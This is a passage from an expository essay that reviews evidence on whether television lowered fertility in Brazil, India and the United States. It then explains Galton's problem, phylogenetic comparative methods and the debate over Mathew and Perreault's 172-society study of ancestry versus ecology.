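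### Which women responded, and how much

Globo had the largest effect on women with little schooling. The 2008 estimates imply that it lowered the yearly chance of a birth by 1.3 percentage points for women with no schooling, about 0.65 points for women with four years, and almost nothing for women with eight. The effect was also stronger in poorer households. La Ferrara and colleagues suggest that richer and better-educated people already knew about other ways of life from reading or friends.

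Age mattered too.

| Age | Average yearly chance of giving birth | Estimated reduction from Globo | Reduction as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 11.4% | 0.2 points (not significant) | 2% |
| 25–34 | 13.6% | 1.1 points | 8% |
| 35–44 | 5.8% | 0.65 points | 11% |

This matches how Brazilian fertility fell. The average woman had about one birth by age 24 in both 1970 and 1991, but by 1991 women stopped having children sooner.

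The effect is modest compared with the whole decline. If women in an area would have averaged 4.4 children, the national rate in 1980, and Globo's arrival lowered births by 6 percent, they would have about 0.26 fewer children on average. That is about a sixth of the 1.5-child fall in the national rate between 1980 and 1991. Globo's contribution to the national decline in those years would be smaller still, because many areas already had Globo in 1980.

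However, these estimates could be too low. If viewers influenced relatives in areas without Globo, births would have fallen there too, and the method would subtract part of television's effect. The method also compared areas that had just received Globo with areas that already had it. Suppose the signal lowers births by 6 in its first decade and by another 6 in its second. In the decade after a town gets the signal, its births fall by 6, but so do births in a town that had already had the signal for ten years, so comparing the two would show no effect. La Ferrara and colleagues did find larger reductions where Globo had been available for longer, so this problem may have affected their main estimate.

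The research on Brazilian soap operas counted births but not grandchildren, so it did not test whether stopping childbearing sooner lowered genetic fitness. The Swedish evidence is not enough to answer that question for poor Brazilian families.

### Checks on where Globo went

La Ferrara and colleagues tested whether Globo tended to enter areas where births were already low or falling. After they controlled for each area's permanent characteristics, earlier fertility did not predict which areas Globo entered. Earlier changes in fertility also did not predict coverage in 1991.

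"Soap Operas and Fertility" also tested areas that did not yet have Globo but would have it by the next census. Future broadcasts can't lower present births, so a clear "effect" there would suggest another cause. The estimate was 0.042 fewer births, with a standard error of 0.028, so it was not statistically different from zero. But it was larger than the 0.027 attributed to Globo itself, and the check is too imprecise to rule out an earlier difference big enough to explain the area-level result.

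They also looked at women who had moved within the previous ten years. A woman's yearly chance of giving birth was about 0.5 percentage points lower if Globo had been available in the area she came from. New jobs or clinics where she now lived would not explain that difference well.

Together, the checks make it likely that Globo's arrival lowered births. The area-level estimate is weak evidence on its own, but the yearly data are more precise, and the effect is concentrated at the ages when Brazilian women were changing their behavior.

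### Children's names and a rival network

La Ferrara and colleagues tested whether viewers copied anything from the novelas by comparing children's names with characters' names. They used lists of fifth-graders in 366 areas, most of them born in 1994, and checked whether the 20 most common names in each area included any of that year's main novela characters. At least one name matched in 33 percent of the areas that had Globo by 1994, but in only 8.5 percent of the others. The gap was about the same after they adjusted for education, wealth and other local characteristics.

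Novela characters tend to have unusual names, so this pattern is hard to explain unless parents took names from the screen. The comparison is small, since only 47 areas lacked Globo and a match occurred in just four of them. It also doesn't show that the same parents copied the characters' family sizes. Limiting family size is harder than choosing a new name, because it can take years of effort and cause arguments with relatives.

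La Ferrara and colleagues also studied SBT, Brazil's second-largest network, which began broadcasting in 1980. SBT relied heavily on imported programs, including Mexican and American soap operas, which Brazilians generally did not see as realistic portraits of their society. Its arrival had no statistically significant effect on births. The researchers cautiously suggest that Globo's programs mattered because viewers could identify with the characters.

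The SBT result is hard to interpret because many SBT viewers had already been watching Globo, so a second network might have added little whatever it showed. Places without Globo provide a fairer test. There, SBT's arrival was associated with a fall of 0.48 percentage points in the yearly chance of a birth, close to the 0.6 for Globo. The SBT estimate has a standard error of 0.38, so the true effect could be zero or larger than Globo's. The names are therefore better evidence than the SBT comparison that content mattered, even though they don't measure births.

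### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) uses a survey of 180 villages in India between 2001 and 2003, during which 21 of them got cable television for the first time. In the year that cable arrived, women became less accepting of wife-beating, less likely to want their next child to be a boy, more independent in some household matters and less likely to be pregnant.

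The Brazilian census couldn't measure these changes in attitude. But in the 2007 version of the study, Jensen and Oster report that fertility fell mainly because women left longer gaps between births. A woman who waits an extra year is less likely to be pregnant during a three-year survey but may end up with just as many children, so the result is weak evidence about family size.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, repeated the analysis with the original data and code. They reproduced most of the results but found that several depended on how Jensen and Oster had combined the survey questions. The index of attitudes to wife-beating included a different question from the one Jensen and Oster had described. Without that question, the effect of cable on the index was smaller and only marginally significant. Cable had no detectable effect on whether a woman thought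 beating was never acceptable.

Women with no education made up 54 percent of the sample, and cable also had almost no effect on their independence or their attitudes to wife-beating. In Brazil, the women with the least schooling responded most. This may be because uneducated Indian women watched less television. Even in villages with cable, only 38 percent of those without a set at home watched every week. Globo's writers used everyday language, and their novelas reached every class.

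The larger problem is that only 21 villages gained cable. Chance events in a few of them could produce an apparent effect, and Iversen and Palmer-Jones warn that any significant result from this survey may be a false positive. They were also surprised that attitudes seemed to shift within a year. Focused campaigns can change behavior that quickly, but cable brought a mixture of programs. Another change in the same villages at the same time might explain the shift.

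Some attitudes also changed among women in households without a television. They may have watched at a neighbor's house or heard about the programs from people who had seen them. The latter would be second-hand transmission, but the survey didn't record where women watched or which programs they chose.

### *16 and Pregnant*

In 2009 the American channel MTV launched *16 and Pregnant*, a reality show that followed pregnant teenagers through the last months of pregnancy and the first days of motherhood. In *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* (2015), Kearney and Levine estimated that the show reduced teenage births by 4.3 percent. Their 2014 working paper attributes 24 percent of the overall decline in American teenage births in that period to the show. An earlier estimate, reported in Brookings' *How MTV's 16 and Pregnant Reduced Teen Births*, was a 5.7 percent reduction in births, or about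 a third of the decline over 18 months.

Because the show reached the whole country at once, Kearney and Levine compared areas by how many people watched it rather than by when it arrived. Teenagers who already wanted to avoid pregnancy might have been more likely to watch, so they predicted each area's audience from how popular MTV had been there before the show existed. If births then fell faster in areas where MTV had already been popular, they attributed the difference to the show.

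This works only if births in those areas would otherwise have followed the same path as births elsewhere. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2020) argue in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* that they would not have. The estimated effect disappeared once they allowed birth rates to follow different trends in areas with different unemployment rates or racial and ethnic composition. They also found an "effect" of the show long before it aired.

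Kearney and Levine had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (2016). They found no sign of different trends from 2005 to 2010, the years they had studied. They also argued that a false effect in one earlier period doesn't rule out a real break in 2009, and that their result survived nearly all the alternative methods their critics had tried.

Trends that differed in an earlier period could have been parallel by 2005, but differences in unemployment are still a serious rival explanation because the United States was in a deep recession when the show began. The estimate disappears when researchers allow for these differences, so it is too weak to support a theory of culture.

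The two sides also disagree about how watching the show might have changed behavior. Kearney and Levine used Google searches and Twitter posts to argue that the show increased interest in contraception and abortion. In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant* (2019), Jaeger and colleagues report that the link was statistically insignificant or negative once they included periods without new episodes.

Even if the show did reduce teenage births, it would be a poor test of the transmitted account of small families. A girl who avoids pregnancy at 16 may still have three children later. She may also have learned that a baby would make her next few years hard, without coming to admire childlessness.

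### What viewers may have responded to

If Globo did lower births, one possible explanation is that couples who watch television in the evening have less sex. This would require no new norm, and any popular channel should have the same effect. But births should then also fall among young couples, and Globo had no clear effect on women under 25. Having less sex also doesn't explain why women chose sterilization, which was one of the main methods behind Brazil's fertility decline. The explanation fits India better, where women mainly left longer gaps between births.

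Information about contraceptives is a more plausible explanation in some of these cases. Trudeau (2014), in *The Role of New Media on Teen Sexual Behaviors and Fertility Outcomes*, notes that *16 and Pregnant* also directed viewers to educational material about sexual health and contraception. A teenager could use this information without changing her mind about when to have children or how many to have. Novelas rarely provided such information, since they didn't explicitly discuss family planning. Globo's other programs might have, and the same transmitter carried both them and the novelas.

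Researchers could separate the effects of information and norms by asking women how many children they want. A program that only explains how to use contraceptives should reduce unwanted births without changing that number, which should fall if viewers adopt a small-family norm. The Brazilian census included no questions about attitudes, so La Ferrara and colleagues couldn't make this comparison.

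Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen studied a randomized radio campaign about contraception in Burkina Faso. Random assignment removes the worry that broadcasters chose places where births were already falling, a problem the Brazilian and American studies could address only indirectly. But a campaign about contraception gives people both information and encouragement, so greater use of contraceptives wouldn't by itself show that anyone wanted a smaller family.

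Status competition is harder to rule out in Brazil because novelas showed wealthy families and luxury goods as well as small families. In a 1994 focus group study that La Ferrara and colleagues describe, middle- and lower-class women used pictures to portray television families and ordinary families. In the pictures, the television families were small, rich and happy, while the ordinary families were poor, had more children and often looked unhappy.

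A viewer could respond to the characters' wealth without caring how many children they had. Seeing richer people every evening could make her feel poor, as in the media explanation on Hanson's list of mismatches, and she might have fewer children so that she could afford a refrigerator or a better apartment. The difference between her and a woman without television would then be largely evoked by the wealth she saw on screen. This explanation also predicts the stronger effect among poor women, who had the most reason to feel poor by comparison.

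Parents naming children after soap opera characters is some evidence that viewers copied the characters and didn't just envy their wealth. SBT's imported soap operas could be further evidence if they showed as much wealth as Globo's, but viewers may not have compared themselves with rich Mexicans or Americans, and the estimates for SBT are imprecise.

Novelas might also have reduced viewers' desire for children through a simpler cue. Rotkirch suggests that seeing babies makes people want one, and people who spend their evenings watching childless characters see fewer babies. But viewers would then be responding to the characters' family sizes, so any difference between viewers and non-viewers would be at least partly transmitted.

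A novela about rich, admired families with five children would help distinguish status competition from copying. If viewers were competing for status, seeing the characters' wealth should still lead viewers to have fewer children. If they were copying people they admired, births should stay the same or rise. Globo's popular evening novelas could not provide this test because their younger heroines never had more than three children.

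## Galton's problem and methods that allow for shared ancestry

Most differences between societies arose long ago, and nobody recorded when. Anthropologists who want to know whether local conditions produce a custom therefore often compare many societies to see whether the custom is more common where those conditions are present. But societies inherit customs from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbors, so they are not independent data points. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton.

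### Galton's objection to Tylor

In 1889, the anthropologist Edward Tylor published one of the first statistical comparisons of societies. He looked for customs that occurred together more often than expected by chance, such as husbands living with their wives' families and avoiding their in-laws. Galton objected in *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* that readers needed to know how independent the peoples Tylor compared were. If several of them had taken a custom from a common source, they would be "duplicate copies of the same original", and counting each one separately would exaggerate the evidence.

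Galton also suggested plotting the customs on a map. Neighbors may have copied a custom from one another, and they usually share a climate, soils and diseases. Almost any two things that cluster in space can therefore appear related. For example, countries with more IKEA stores have won more Nobel prizes. Both are concentrated in northern Europe, so each additional northern European country looks like further evidence of a link.

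### Eight societies and one coincidence

Suppose four societies in one language family live in rainforest and forbid couples to have sex for a year after a birth. Four societies in another family live on grassland and have no such rule. Fisher's exact test, a common way to analyze such counts, gives the probability of an association at least this strong if habitat and the rule were unrelated. Of the 70 ways to choose which four of the eight societies have the rule, only two produce a perfect association, one with all four forest societies and one with all four grassland societies. The probability is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, which most researchers would call significant.

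But the first family's ancestors may have moved into the forest and adopted the rule just once, before they separated into four peoples. If their descendants stayed there and kept the rule, there is only one coincidence to explain.

That coincidence may not be surprising. Suppose the two families separated 5,000 years ago, and each remained a single people until it split into four societies 1,000 years ago. The family tree then has two branches of 4,000 years and eight of 1,000, or 16,000 years in all. If the rule changed only once, it changed on a long branch, because all four societies in each family have the same rule. Suppose habitat also changed only once, for unrelated reasons, and was equally likely to change at any point on the tree. A change on either long branch would produce a perfect association, and these branches make up half of the total, so the probability is one in two rather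 than one in 35.

The association would be better evidence if it had arisen more than once. Suppose that in each family, two sister societies live in the forest and have the rule, while the other two live on grassland and lack it. The overall counts are the same, so Fisher's test still gives 0.03. But each trait must now have changed at least twice, and the two traits changed together in both families.

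### Sampling distant societies

An early remedy was to choose societies distant from one another in both ancestry and location. The best-known example is the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a list of 186 societies that Murdock and White published in 1969. In the example above, this approach would leave one society from each family, which is too few to test anything.

Distant sampling also doesn't fully remove the problem. Evans, Greenhill and colleagues (2021), in *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution*, report that societies in the standard sample are still far from independent. Excluding closely related societies also removes some of the most useful comparisons. If two such societies live in different habitats and have different customs, their shared inheritance can't explain the difference in customs.

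Phylogenetic comparative methods keep related societies in the sample and use a tree of descent to allow for their common history. Researchers usually build the tree by comparing different languages' words for basic things such as "hand" and "bird". Evans and colleagues think these trees generally match the history of populations better than trees built from other cultural traits.

### Independent contrasts

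The biologist Joseph Felsenstein introduced the method of independent contrasts in 1985. Researchers who use it analyze differences between societies instead of the societies themselves. If A and B are sister societies, and so are C and D, they calculate the differences between A and B, between C and D, and between the estimated ancestors of the two pairs. Each difference arose after a separate split, so no part of the history is counted twice. They then check whether differences in one trait correlate with differences in the other.

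Peoples who separated longer ago have had more time to grow different. Researchers usually assume that traits drift up and down at random, which makes the typical difference grow with the square root of time, so they divide each difference by the square root of the time since the split. A gap of two births per woman between peoples who separated 100 years ago then counts the same as a gap of four between peoples who separated 400 years ago.

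In the original eight-society example, all the differences within each family are zero, so the eight societies provide only one piece of evidence, the contrast between the two families.

Nunn, Borgerhoff Mulder and Langley (2006), in *Comparative Methods for Studying Cultural Trait Evolution*, tested the method on simulated societies whose history they knew. Each simulation began with one society on a grid of 36 cells and ran for 60 generations. Societies could die out, colonize adjacent empty cells, pass traits to neighbors and change at random. In one set of simulations, the two traits were unrelated, so any significant correlation was a false positive.

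When societies inherited traits but never borrowed them, an ordinary analysis that ignored shared ancestry gave false positives 30.5 percent of the time on average. Independent contrasts gave false positives 5.1 percent of the time, close to the 5 percent a significance test should allow.

### Regression on a tree

Phylogenetic regression also allows for shared ancestry, and it can test several possible causes at once. In an ordinary regression, each society has an error, which is the part of its birth rate or custom that the measured conditions don't explain. The model assumes that one society's error gives no information about another's. In a phylogenetic regression, related societies can have similar errors:

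*yᵢ* = *a* + *bxᵢ* + *eᵢ*, where the correlation between *eᵢ* and *eⱼ* is *λ* × *tᵢⱼ*/*T*.

Here *yᵢ* is the trait in society *i*, *xᵢ* is a local condition and *eᵢ* is the error. *T* is the age of the whole tree, and *tᵢⱼ* is how long societies *i* and *j* shared a history before they separated. Pagel's lambda (*λ*) measures how closely the errors follow the tree. When *λ* is 0, the errors don't depend on the tree and the model becomes an ordinary regression. A value of 1 means that the errors of related societies are as similar as random drift along the tree would predict.

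In the eight-society example, members of a family shared ancestors for 4,000 of the tree's 5,000 years, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8 if *λ* is 1 and 0.4 if it is 0.5. For estimating the family's average, four societies with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, because 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8) is 1.18. At a correlation of 0.4, they provide about as much as 1.8.

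Researchers estimate *λ* from the data, so they don't have to assume that a custom follows the tree. Minocher and colleagues, for example, used phylogenetic regression to compare 11 possible predictors of marriage patterns around the world. Disease risk and competition between men explained the patterns best.

### Models of correlated change

Many customs are either present or absent, and in 1994 Pagel published a method for pairs of such traits. Researchers have applied it to cattle and descent rules. In a matrilineal society, people belong to their mother's kin group, and in a patrilineal one they belong to their father's. A society can be matrilineal or patrilineal, with or without cattle, which gives four possible states.

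Researchers use the tree to estimate how often societies move between these states, changing one trait at a time. They compare two models. In the independent model, cattle don't affect how often descent rules change, and descent rules don't affect how often people gain or lose cattle. This model has four rates, one for each direction of change in each trait. The dependent model has eight, because each rate can vary with the other trait. If the dependent model fits the data better by enough to justify the four extra rates, the traits probably did not change independently.

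The rates can also suggest which trait changed first. Suppose matrilineal societies become patrilineal at a rate of 0.1 per thousand years without cattle and 0.5 with them. Over 1,000 years, about 10 percent of those without cattle would switch, compared with 39 percent of those that kept cattle throughout. If matrilineal and patrilineal societies acquired cattle at the same rate, then cattle more likely led to patrilineal descent than the reverse.

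A better fit is weak evidence if the traits changed together only once, even if dozens of descendant societies kept both. Researchers therefore also need to estimate how many separate times the traits changed together.

### Cattle and matrilineal descent in Africa

In 1961, David Aberle found that matriliny was rare in societies with large domestic animals, and wrote that "the cow is the enemy of matriliny". Holden, Sear and Mace, in *Matriliny as daughter-biased investment*, note that his figures are open to Galton's objection. For example, Aberle found a slight tendency for foragers to be matrilineal, but the tendency may have appeared only because several of the matrilineal foraging societies were Native American and not independent of one another.

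*Spread of cattle led to the loss of matrilineal descent in Africa* (Holden and Mace, 2003) tested whether matrilineal societies became patrilineal after acquiring cattle. It applied Pagel's method to 68 populations that spoke Bantu or closely related languages, using a tree of those languages. It concluded that adopting cattle led societies to replace matrilineal descent with patrilineal or mixed systems.

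This finding fits the earlier argument that cattle give parents a reason to favor sons. It is better evidence than Aberle's comparison because it depends on changes along the tree, not on how many societies have each combination today. But researchers disagree about whether the first Bantu speakers were matrilineal or patrilineal. If they were patrilineal, some of today's patrilineal herders may never have had matrilineal ancestors, and fewer switches to patrilineal descent would support the conclusion.

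The result also doesn't show whether families responded to their own new wealth or copied successful neighbors. Farmers may instead have acquired cattle and patrilineal customs from the same herding people. Researchers could test this by comparing farmers who got cattle from patrilineal herders with farmers who got them from matrilineal neighbors. If both groups became patrilineal, borrowing the customs along with the cattle would be a poor explanation.

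### Adding distance on the map

A language tree can't account for what unrelated neighbors share. Some recent models, called spatio-phylogenetic models, therefore allow for distance as well as ancestry. In a simple version, the expected similarity between the errors of two societies (their covariance) is

*A* × *tᵢⱼ*/*T* + *D* × exp(−*dᵢⱼ*/*r*),

where *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between the societies and *r* sets how quickly resemblance fades with distance. If *r* is 300 kilometers, the second term falls to 37 percent of *D* at 300 kilometers and 5 percent at 900. Researchers estimate *A* and *D* to see how much of the unexplained resemblance follows ancestry and how much follows location.

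Allowing for location can change a study's conclusion. Turvey and Pettorelli found that parts of New Guinea with more threatened languages had fewer threatened mammals. But languages are most endangered in the lowlands and mammals in the highlands, probably for separate reasons, so sampling more places within each region mostly repeats the same contrast. Cardillo, Bromham and Greenhill found no significant association after allowing for location.

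But distance is a crude measure of contact. Researchers often measure it between the centers of two societies' territories, and territories tend to be larger farther from the equator. Two bordering societies with territories 200 kilometers wide have centers ten times as far apart as two bordering societies with territories 20 kilometers wide. Evans and colleagues warn that researchers may therefore underestimate borrowing outside the tropics. A map from one date also leaves out earlier migrations, and distance doesn't account for contact through long-distance trade, religion or conquest. Evans and colleagues suggest using shared borders, known contact networks or historical travel times instead.

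Some researchers measure a society's opportunity to borrow a custom by how common the custom is among its neighbors. This measure is worse, because any custom that clusters in space will appear to have spread from neighbors. If each forest village independently adopted the rule about sex after birth, every village in the middle of the forest would still be surrounded by villages with the rule.

### What borrowing does to the methods

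When Nunn and colleagues let simulated societies pass traits to their neighbors, false positives became more common. They tried probabilities of up to 0.15 per neighbor in each generation. At the highest probability, a society with four neighbors has a 48 percent chance each generation of receiving traits from at least one. Independent contrasts still did better than the ordinary analysis when borrowing was rare. But in some simulations with more borrowing, independent contrasts did worse, and both methods gave far too many false positives.

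In these simulations, a society that borrowed one trait always took the other from the same neighbor. Nunn, Arnold and colleagues (2010), in *Simulating Trait Evolution for Cross-Cultural Comparison*, explain that the history of both traits then differs from the tree used to analyze them. The estimated correlations were still centered on zero, but their variance was about three times what it should have been, so strong correlations arose by chance more often.

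The results differ if societies borrow each trait separately. *Is horizontal transmission really a problem for phylogenetic comparative methods?* (2010) used similar simulations and found that a tree-based method correctly reported no correlation even at the highest rates of borrowing.

| How traits spread between neighbors | Analysis that ignores the tree | Tree-based analysis |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | Many false positives | About the expected number |
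| Each trait separately | Many false positives | Accurate even with frequent borrowing |
| Both traits together | False positives increase with borrowing | False positives increase with borrowing |

Joint borrowing is a serious concern in research on fertility because a community might adopt both schools and a preference for small families from the same missionaries or the same neighboring town. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* similarly warns that ignoring links between traits can bias tree-based studies.

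An association between a practice and an environment can be real even when people borrowed the practice, as Nunn and colleagues accept in their 2010 article. For example, herders in dry country may adopt camels from another people because camels survive there. Keeping camels could then be evidence of adaptation to local conditions, even though the herders learned it from others.

In simulations by Nunn and colleagues, checking whether a trait followed ancestry or location more closely did not reliably separate inheritance from borrowing. They used Mantel tests, which compare tables of distances between every pair of societies. Societies that were close on the ancestral tree were usually also close on the geographic grid, and the two sets of distances were significantly correlated in more than 99 percent of simulations. Even without borrowing, differences in a trait were significantly related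 to geographic distance 45.7 percent of the time. With the most borrowing, they were still related to distance on the tree 63.5 percent of the time.

Controlling for both kinds of distance at once did not solve the problem. When societies never borrowed, this version of the test still gave false positives about 15.5 percent of the time, three times the expected rate.

### Uncertain trees and poor fits

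The tree can also be wrong. Bayesian methods produce many possible trees, each with an estimated probability, and researchers can repeat their analysis across them. If cattle predict patriliny on nearly all of the likely trees, the result doesn't depend on where one uncertain branch is placed. *Geography is not destiny* uses a Bayesian tree of all living languages, although its main analysis relies on a single summary tree.

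In *Does horizontal transmission invalidate cultural phylogenies?*, Greenhill, Currie and Gray (2009) simulated languages that borrowed words from one another and found that realistic amounts of borrowing had little effect on the shape of the estimated language tree. The estimated dates were slightly less reliable and tended to be too recent. These dating errors could affect independent contrasts if they distorted some branches more than others, because the method adjusts each difference for the time since the split.

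A language tree can be correct and still not show how a custom spread. Evans and colleagues say that reconstructing the history of Christianity on a tree of Indo-European languages would make no sense, because the religion spread much later than the languages did and by other routes. The same problem could arise with a norm about family size that spread through churches.

The distribution of a custom may not match the tree even if every society with the custom inherited it. Swedish is more closely related to English than to Spanish, but its word for the sun is *sol*, as in Spanish. The ancestor of English and Swedish apparently had two words for the sun, and each language kept a different one, so Swedish did not borrow *sol* from Spanish. Similarly, an ancestral society might have had two marriage customs, and different descendants might have kept different ones.

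The retention index, (*g* − *s*)/(*g* − *m*), is one measure of how well a custom fits a tree. *s* is the smallest number of changes that could produce the custom's distribution on the tree, while *m* and *g* are the smallest numbers needed on the best-fitting and worst-fitting trees possible. In the original eight-society example, *s* and *m* are 1 because one change is enough, and *g* is 4, so the index is 1. If two sister societies in each family have the rule, *s* is 2 and the index falls to 0.67.

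Nunn and colleagues found that an index above about 0.6 usually meant little borrowing. A low index was uninformative, because traits that change quickly also fit the tree poorly, and the speed of change affected the index more than borrowing did. *African harps as units of cultural evolution* lists other possible reasons for a poor fit, including independent invention, similar practical pressures and mistakes in recording the traits.

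Recording errors are a particular risk in comparisons of many societies. Observations of different societies may be decades or even centuries apart, and databases often give a single value for a custom that varies within a society. If one society's family size was recorded in 1930 and its neighbor's in 1990, much of the difference may reflect a decline that both went through.

Historical records can help check a reconstruction. Watts and colleagues used a language tree to study belief in moralizing high gods in Austronesian societies, which are spread across Southeast Asia and the Pacific. They inferred that the belief appeared fairly recently, which fits the history of Muslim trade in Southeast Asia and suggests that these societies borrowed it from traders.

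### When relatives live in similar places

A perfect fit to a tree doesn't show that anyone learned the custom. In the original example, the rule about sex after childbirth has a retention index of 1. The four forest societies are also the four members of one family, so the index would still be 1 if rainforest life evoked the rule in each generation without any copying.

Related communities often live in similar places. New communities usually settle near the ones they came from, and farmers who move tend to choose land that suits their crops. Tree-based methods can't allow for this by themselves. Hyafil and Baumard point out that these methods come from the study of genes and so include no evoked component.

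*λ* doesn't measure how much of a custom people learned. Suppose malaria risk fully determines family size in a group of societies, with no copying, and related societies have similar risks because they live near one another. If a researcher leaves malaria risk out of the regression, the unexplained differences in family size will follow the tree, and *λ* could be close to 1. Including malaria risk removes the pattern. A high *λ* can therefore mean that people inherited something or that related societies share a condition nobody measured.

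The conditions that evoke a behavior may also be partly inherited. Children of herders usually become herders because their parents teach them the work and leave them the animals. If herding evokes a quick temper, the temper will follow the pattern of shared ancestry because herding is transmitted, even if nobody teaches the temper itself.

Statistical corrections for ancestry can also be biased against the evoked account. Evans and colleagues note that phylogenetic regression in effect attributes similarities to descent first, then tests whether local conditions explain what remains. Spatio-phylogenetic models do the same with descent and borrowing together. If related and neighboring societies share the condition that matters, its effect may be hard to detect after the correction. Failure to find an effect would then be weak evidence for transmission.

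Correcting for shared ancestry can also hide transmission. Spolaore and Wacziarg used distance from French on a language tree to estimate how easily the practice of having small families could spread across Europe. A researcher who controlled for relatedness on the same tree might remove part of the effect they were trying to measure. Controlling for ancestry therefore makes more sense when testing the effect of a habitat or a crop than when testing whether a norm spread between related peoples.

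Even a sample of hundreds of societies may include only a few clear cases of related societies living in different conditions or unrelated societies living in similar ones. This is part of the difficulty in the dispute over 172 North American societies, many of which have neighbors that are related to them and live in similar environments.

Comparing societies' averages might not show whom people learned a custom from, even if researchers could show that they had learned it. In the simulations in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, the population average of a trait that can take any value gave no detectable information about how people had transmitted it. Sorting people into more than three groups by their trait values preserved more information. This suggests that researchers studying fertility should record how many women have each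 number of children, as well as the average.

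## Measuring how much behavior follows ecology and how much follows ancestry

In *Behavioural variation in 172 small-scale societies*, Mathew and Perreault (2015) tried to measure how much ancestry matters compared with the environment, whereas researchers who use tree-based regression usually control for shared ancestry to test some other cause. The evoked account predicts that tribes in similar environments will behave alike, and the transmitted account predicts that related tribes will.

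### 172 tribes and 457 traits

Mathew and Perreault coded 457 traits as present or absent in each of 172 Native American tribes of western North America, who lived in places ranging from the coast to deserts and high mountains. The traits cover subsistence, technology, economic organization, settlement, marriage, kinship and ritual, according to ASU News' *How we were raised, not physical environment, explains human behavior*. Mathew and Perreault fitted a logistic regression to each trait to estimate how much each predictor raises or lowers the odds that a tribe has it.

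The predictors described a tribe's local environment, its place on a language tree, or its geographic location. Mathew and Perreault grouped language and location as cultural history, since people can learn from ancestors or neighbors. They then added up the absolute values of the coefficients in each group. For example, if a trait had ecological coefficients of 0.5 and −0.8, ecology would score 1.3.

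Cultural history had the higher score for about 70 percent of the traits. Mathew and Perreault concluded that people acquire their behavior mainly through social learning over many generations. The effect also seemed to last a very long time. Santa Fe Institute's *Social learning, not range of environments, best explains span of human behavior* (2015) reports that tribes speaking Na-Dene languages behaved more like one another than like speakers of Amerind languages, a proposed grouping of most other Native American languages. The Na-Dene languages may have last shared a common ancestor 15,000 years ago.

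### Why more predictors give a higher score

Towner, Grote and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *Problems modelling behavioural variation across Western North American Indian societies*, object that these scores grow with the number of predictors, even if no predictor has any effect. Chance pushes each estimated coefficient a little above or below zero, and ignoring the signs turns all these errors into positive numbers. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation *σ*, the average size of a coefficient is *σ*√(2/π), or about 0.8*σ*. The expected score for *M* useless predictors is therefore

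*M* × *σ*√(2/π) ≈ 0.8*Mσ*.

The two sides agree that there were 17 predictors but, without explaining why, divide them differently.

| Who counted | Ecological predictors | Cultural-history predictors | Expected scores if all are useless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towner and colleagues | 6 | 11 | 4.8*σ* and 8.8*σ* | 1.83 |
| Mathew and Perreault | 7 | 10 | 5.6*σ* and 8.0*σ* | 1.43 |

On either count, cultural history should score higher than ecology even if neither group of predictors matters. The claim about deep history has the same problem. The analyses that reached furthest back on the language tree used eight language predictors and the shallowest used three, so the deeper ones would have scored higher by chance.

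Mathew and Perreault (2016) reply in *Cultural history, not ecological environment, is the main determinant of human behaviour* that their method of choosing models prevents this. For each trait, they had compared all 131,071 possible combinations of predictors and kept the one with the best Akaike information criterion score. Because that criterion penalizes every extra predictor, they expected useless ones to drop out.

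Most useless predictors would drop out of the model, but enough would remain to favor the larger group of predictors. Suppose all 17 predictors are useless and uncorrelated. In a large sample, each has about a 16 percent chance of improving the fit enough to stay in the model. On Towner and colleagues' count, cultural history would have the higher score for about 66 percent of traits and ecology for about 28 percent. The rest would have no predictors left. On Mathew and Perreault's own count, cultural history would lead for about 59 percent. The published figure of 70 percent is not far above either estimate.

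Mathew and Perreault also subtracted the amount expected by chance from each coefficient and report that the results stayed the same. This is a better answer, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. A useless predictor stays in the model only if its coefficient is at least 1.4 standard errors from zero, and the useless predictors that stay are about 1.9 standard errors from zero on average. Subtracting 0.8 still leaves each with 1.1, so the group with more predictors keeps an advantage. They could have found a fairer baseline by assigning each trait to tribes at random, repeating the analysis many times, and counting how often cultural history appeared to matter more than ecology.

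### Failed models, bent maps and a single best model

Some of the regressions gave impossible results. For the trait "salt added to food", every group of predictors had a score above 3 quadrillion. For comparison, a coefficient of 5 multiplies the odds of a trait by about 150. Scores this large can arise when a predictor perfectly separates the tribes that have a trait from those that don't. When Towner and colleagues repeated the analysis, 24 of the 457 models failed to converge, meaning that the software never reached a stable estimate, and at least 29 had extreme scores.

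Mathew and Perreault replied that removing those 29 traits made no difference. Only 12 of the 24 failed models were for those traits. The other 12 account for less than 3 percent of the remaining 428 traits, too few to change the overall result much.

Towner and colleagues also objected to how Mathew and Perreault had summarized language and location using principal component analysis, which condenses many columns of data into a few scores. The columns are supposed to hold attributes of each tribe, but the critics said that these held distances between tribes. When they plotted the scores for location, the map of western North America was bent into a curve, and tribes at very different latitudes could have the same score.

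Mathew and Perreault answered that the language tables did hold attributes, because they recorded which language groups each tribe belonged to. That seems to answer the criticism for language, where the critics had expected distortion but had not demonstrated it. For location, Mathew and Perreault said that each column gave a tribe's distance from a possible source of new customs. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the distortion in the map. It is unclear whether the distortion made location look more or less important.

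The last statistical objection is that Mathew and Perreault used only the best model for each trait. Several models often fit almost equally well, and one might include a language predictor where another includes rainfall. Towner and colleagues recommended averaging across the good models, or comparing a few chosen in advance, such as ecology alone, history alone and both together. Mathew and Perreault replied, correctly, that comparing a few models would not show the relative sizes of the effects, but they did not address averaging.

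### What the study still supports

Mathew and Perreault report that the best models for almost all traits included both ecology and cultural history. If every predictor were useless, the best models would include both for only a little over half of the traits. Both kinds of predictor therefore probably do help predict most traits, although Galton's problem can make useless predictors look helpful more often. The claims that history matters more than ecology, and that its influence lasts 15,000 years, need a new analysis.

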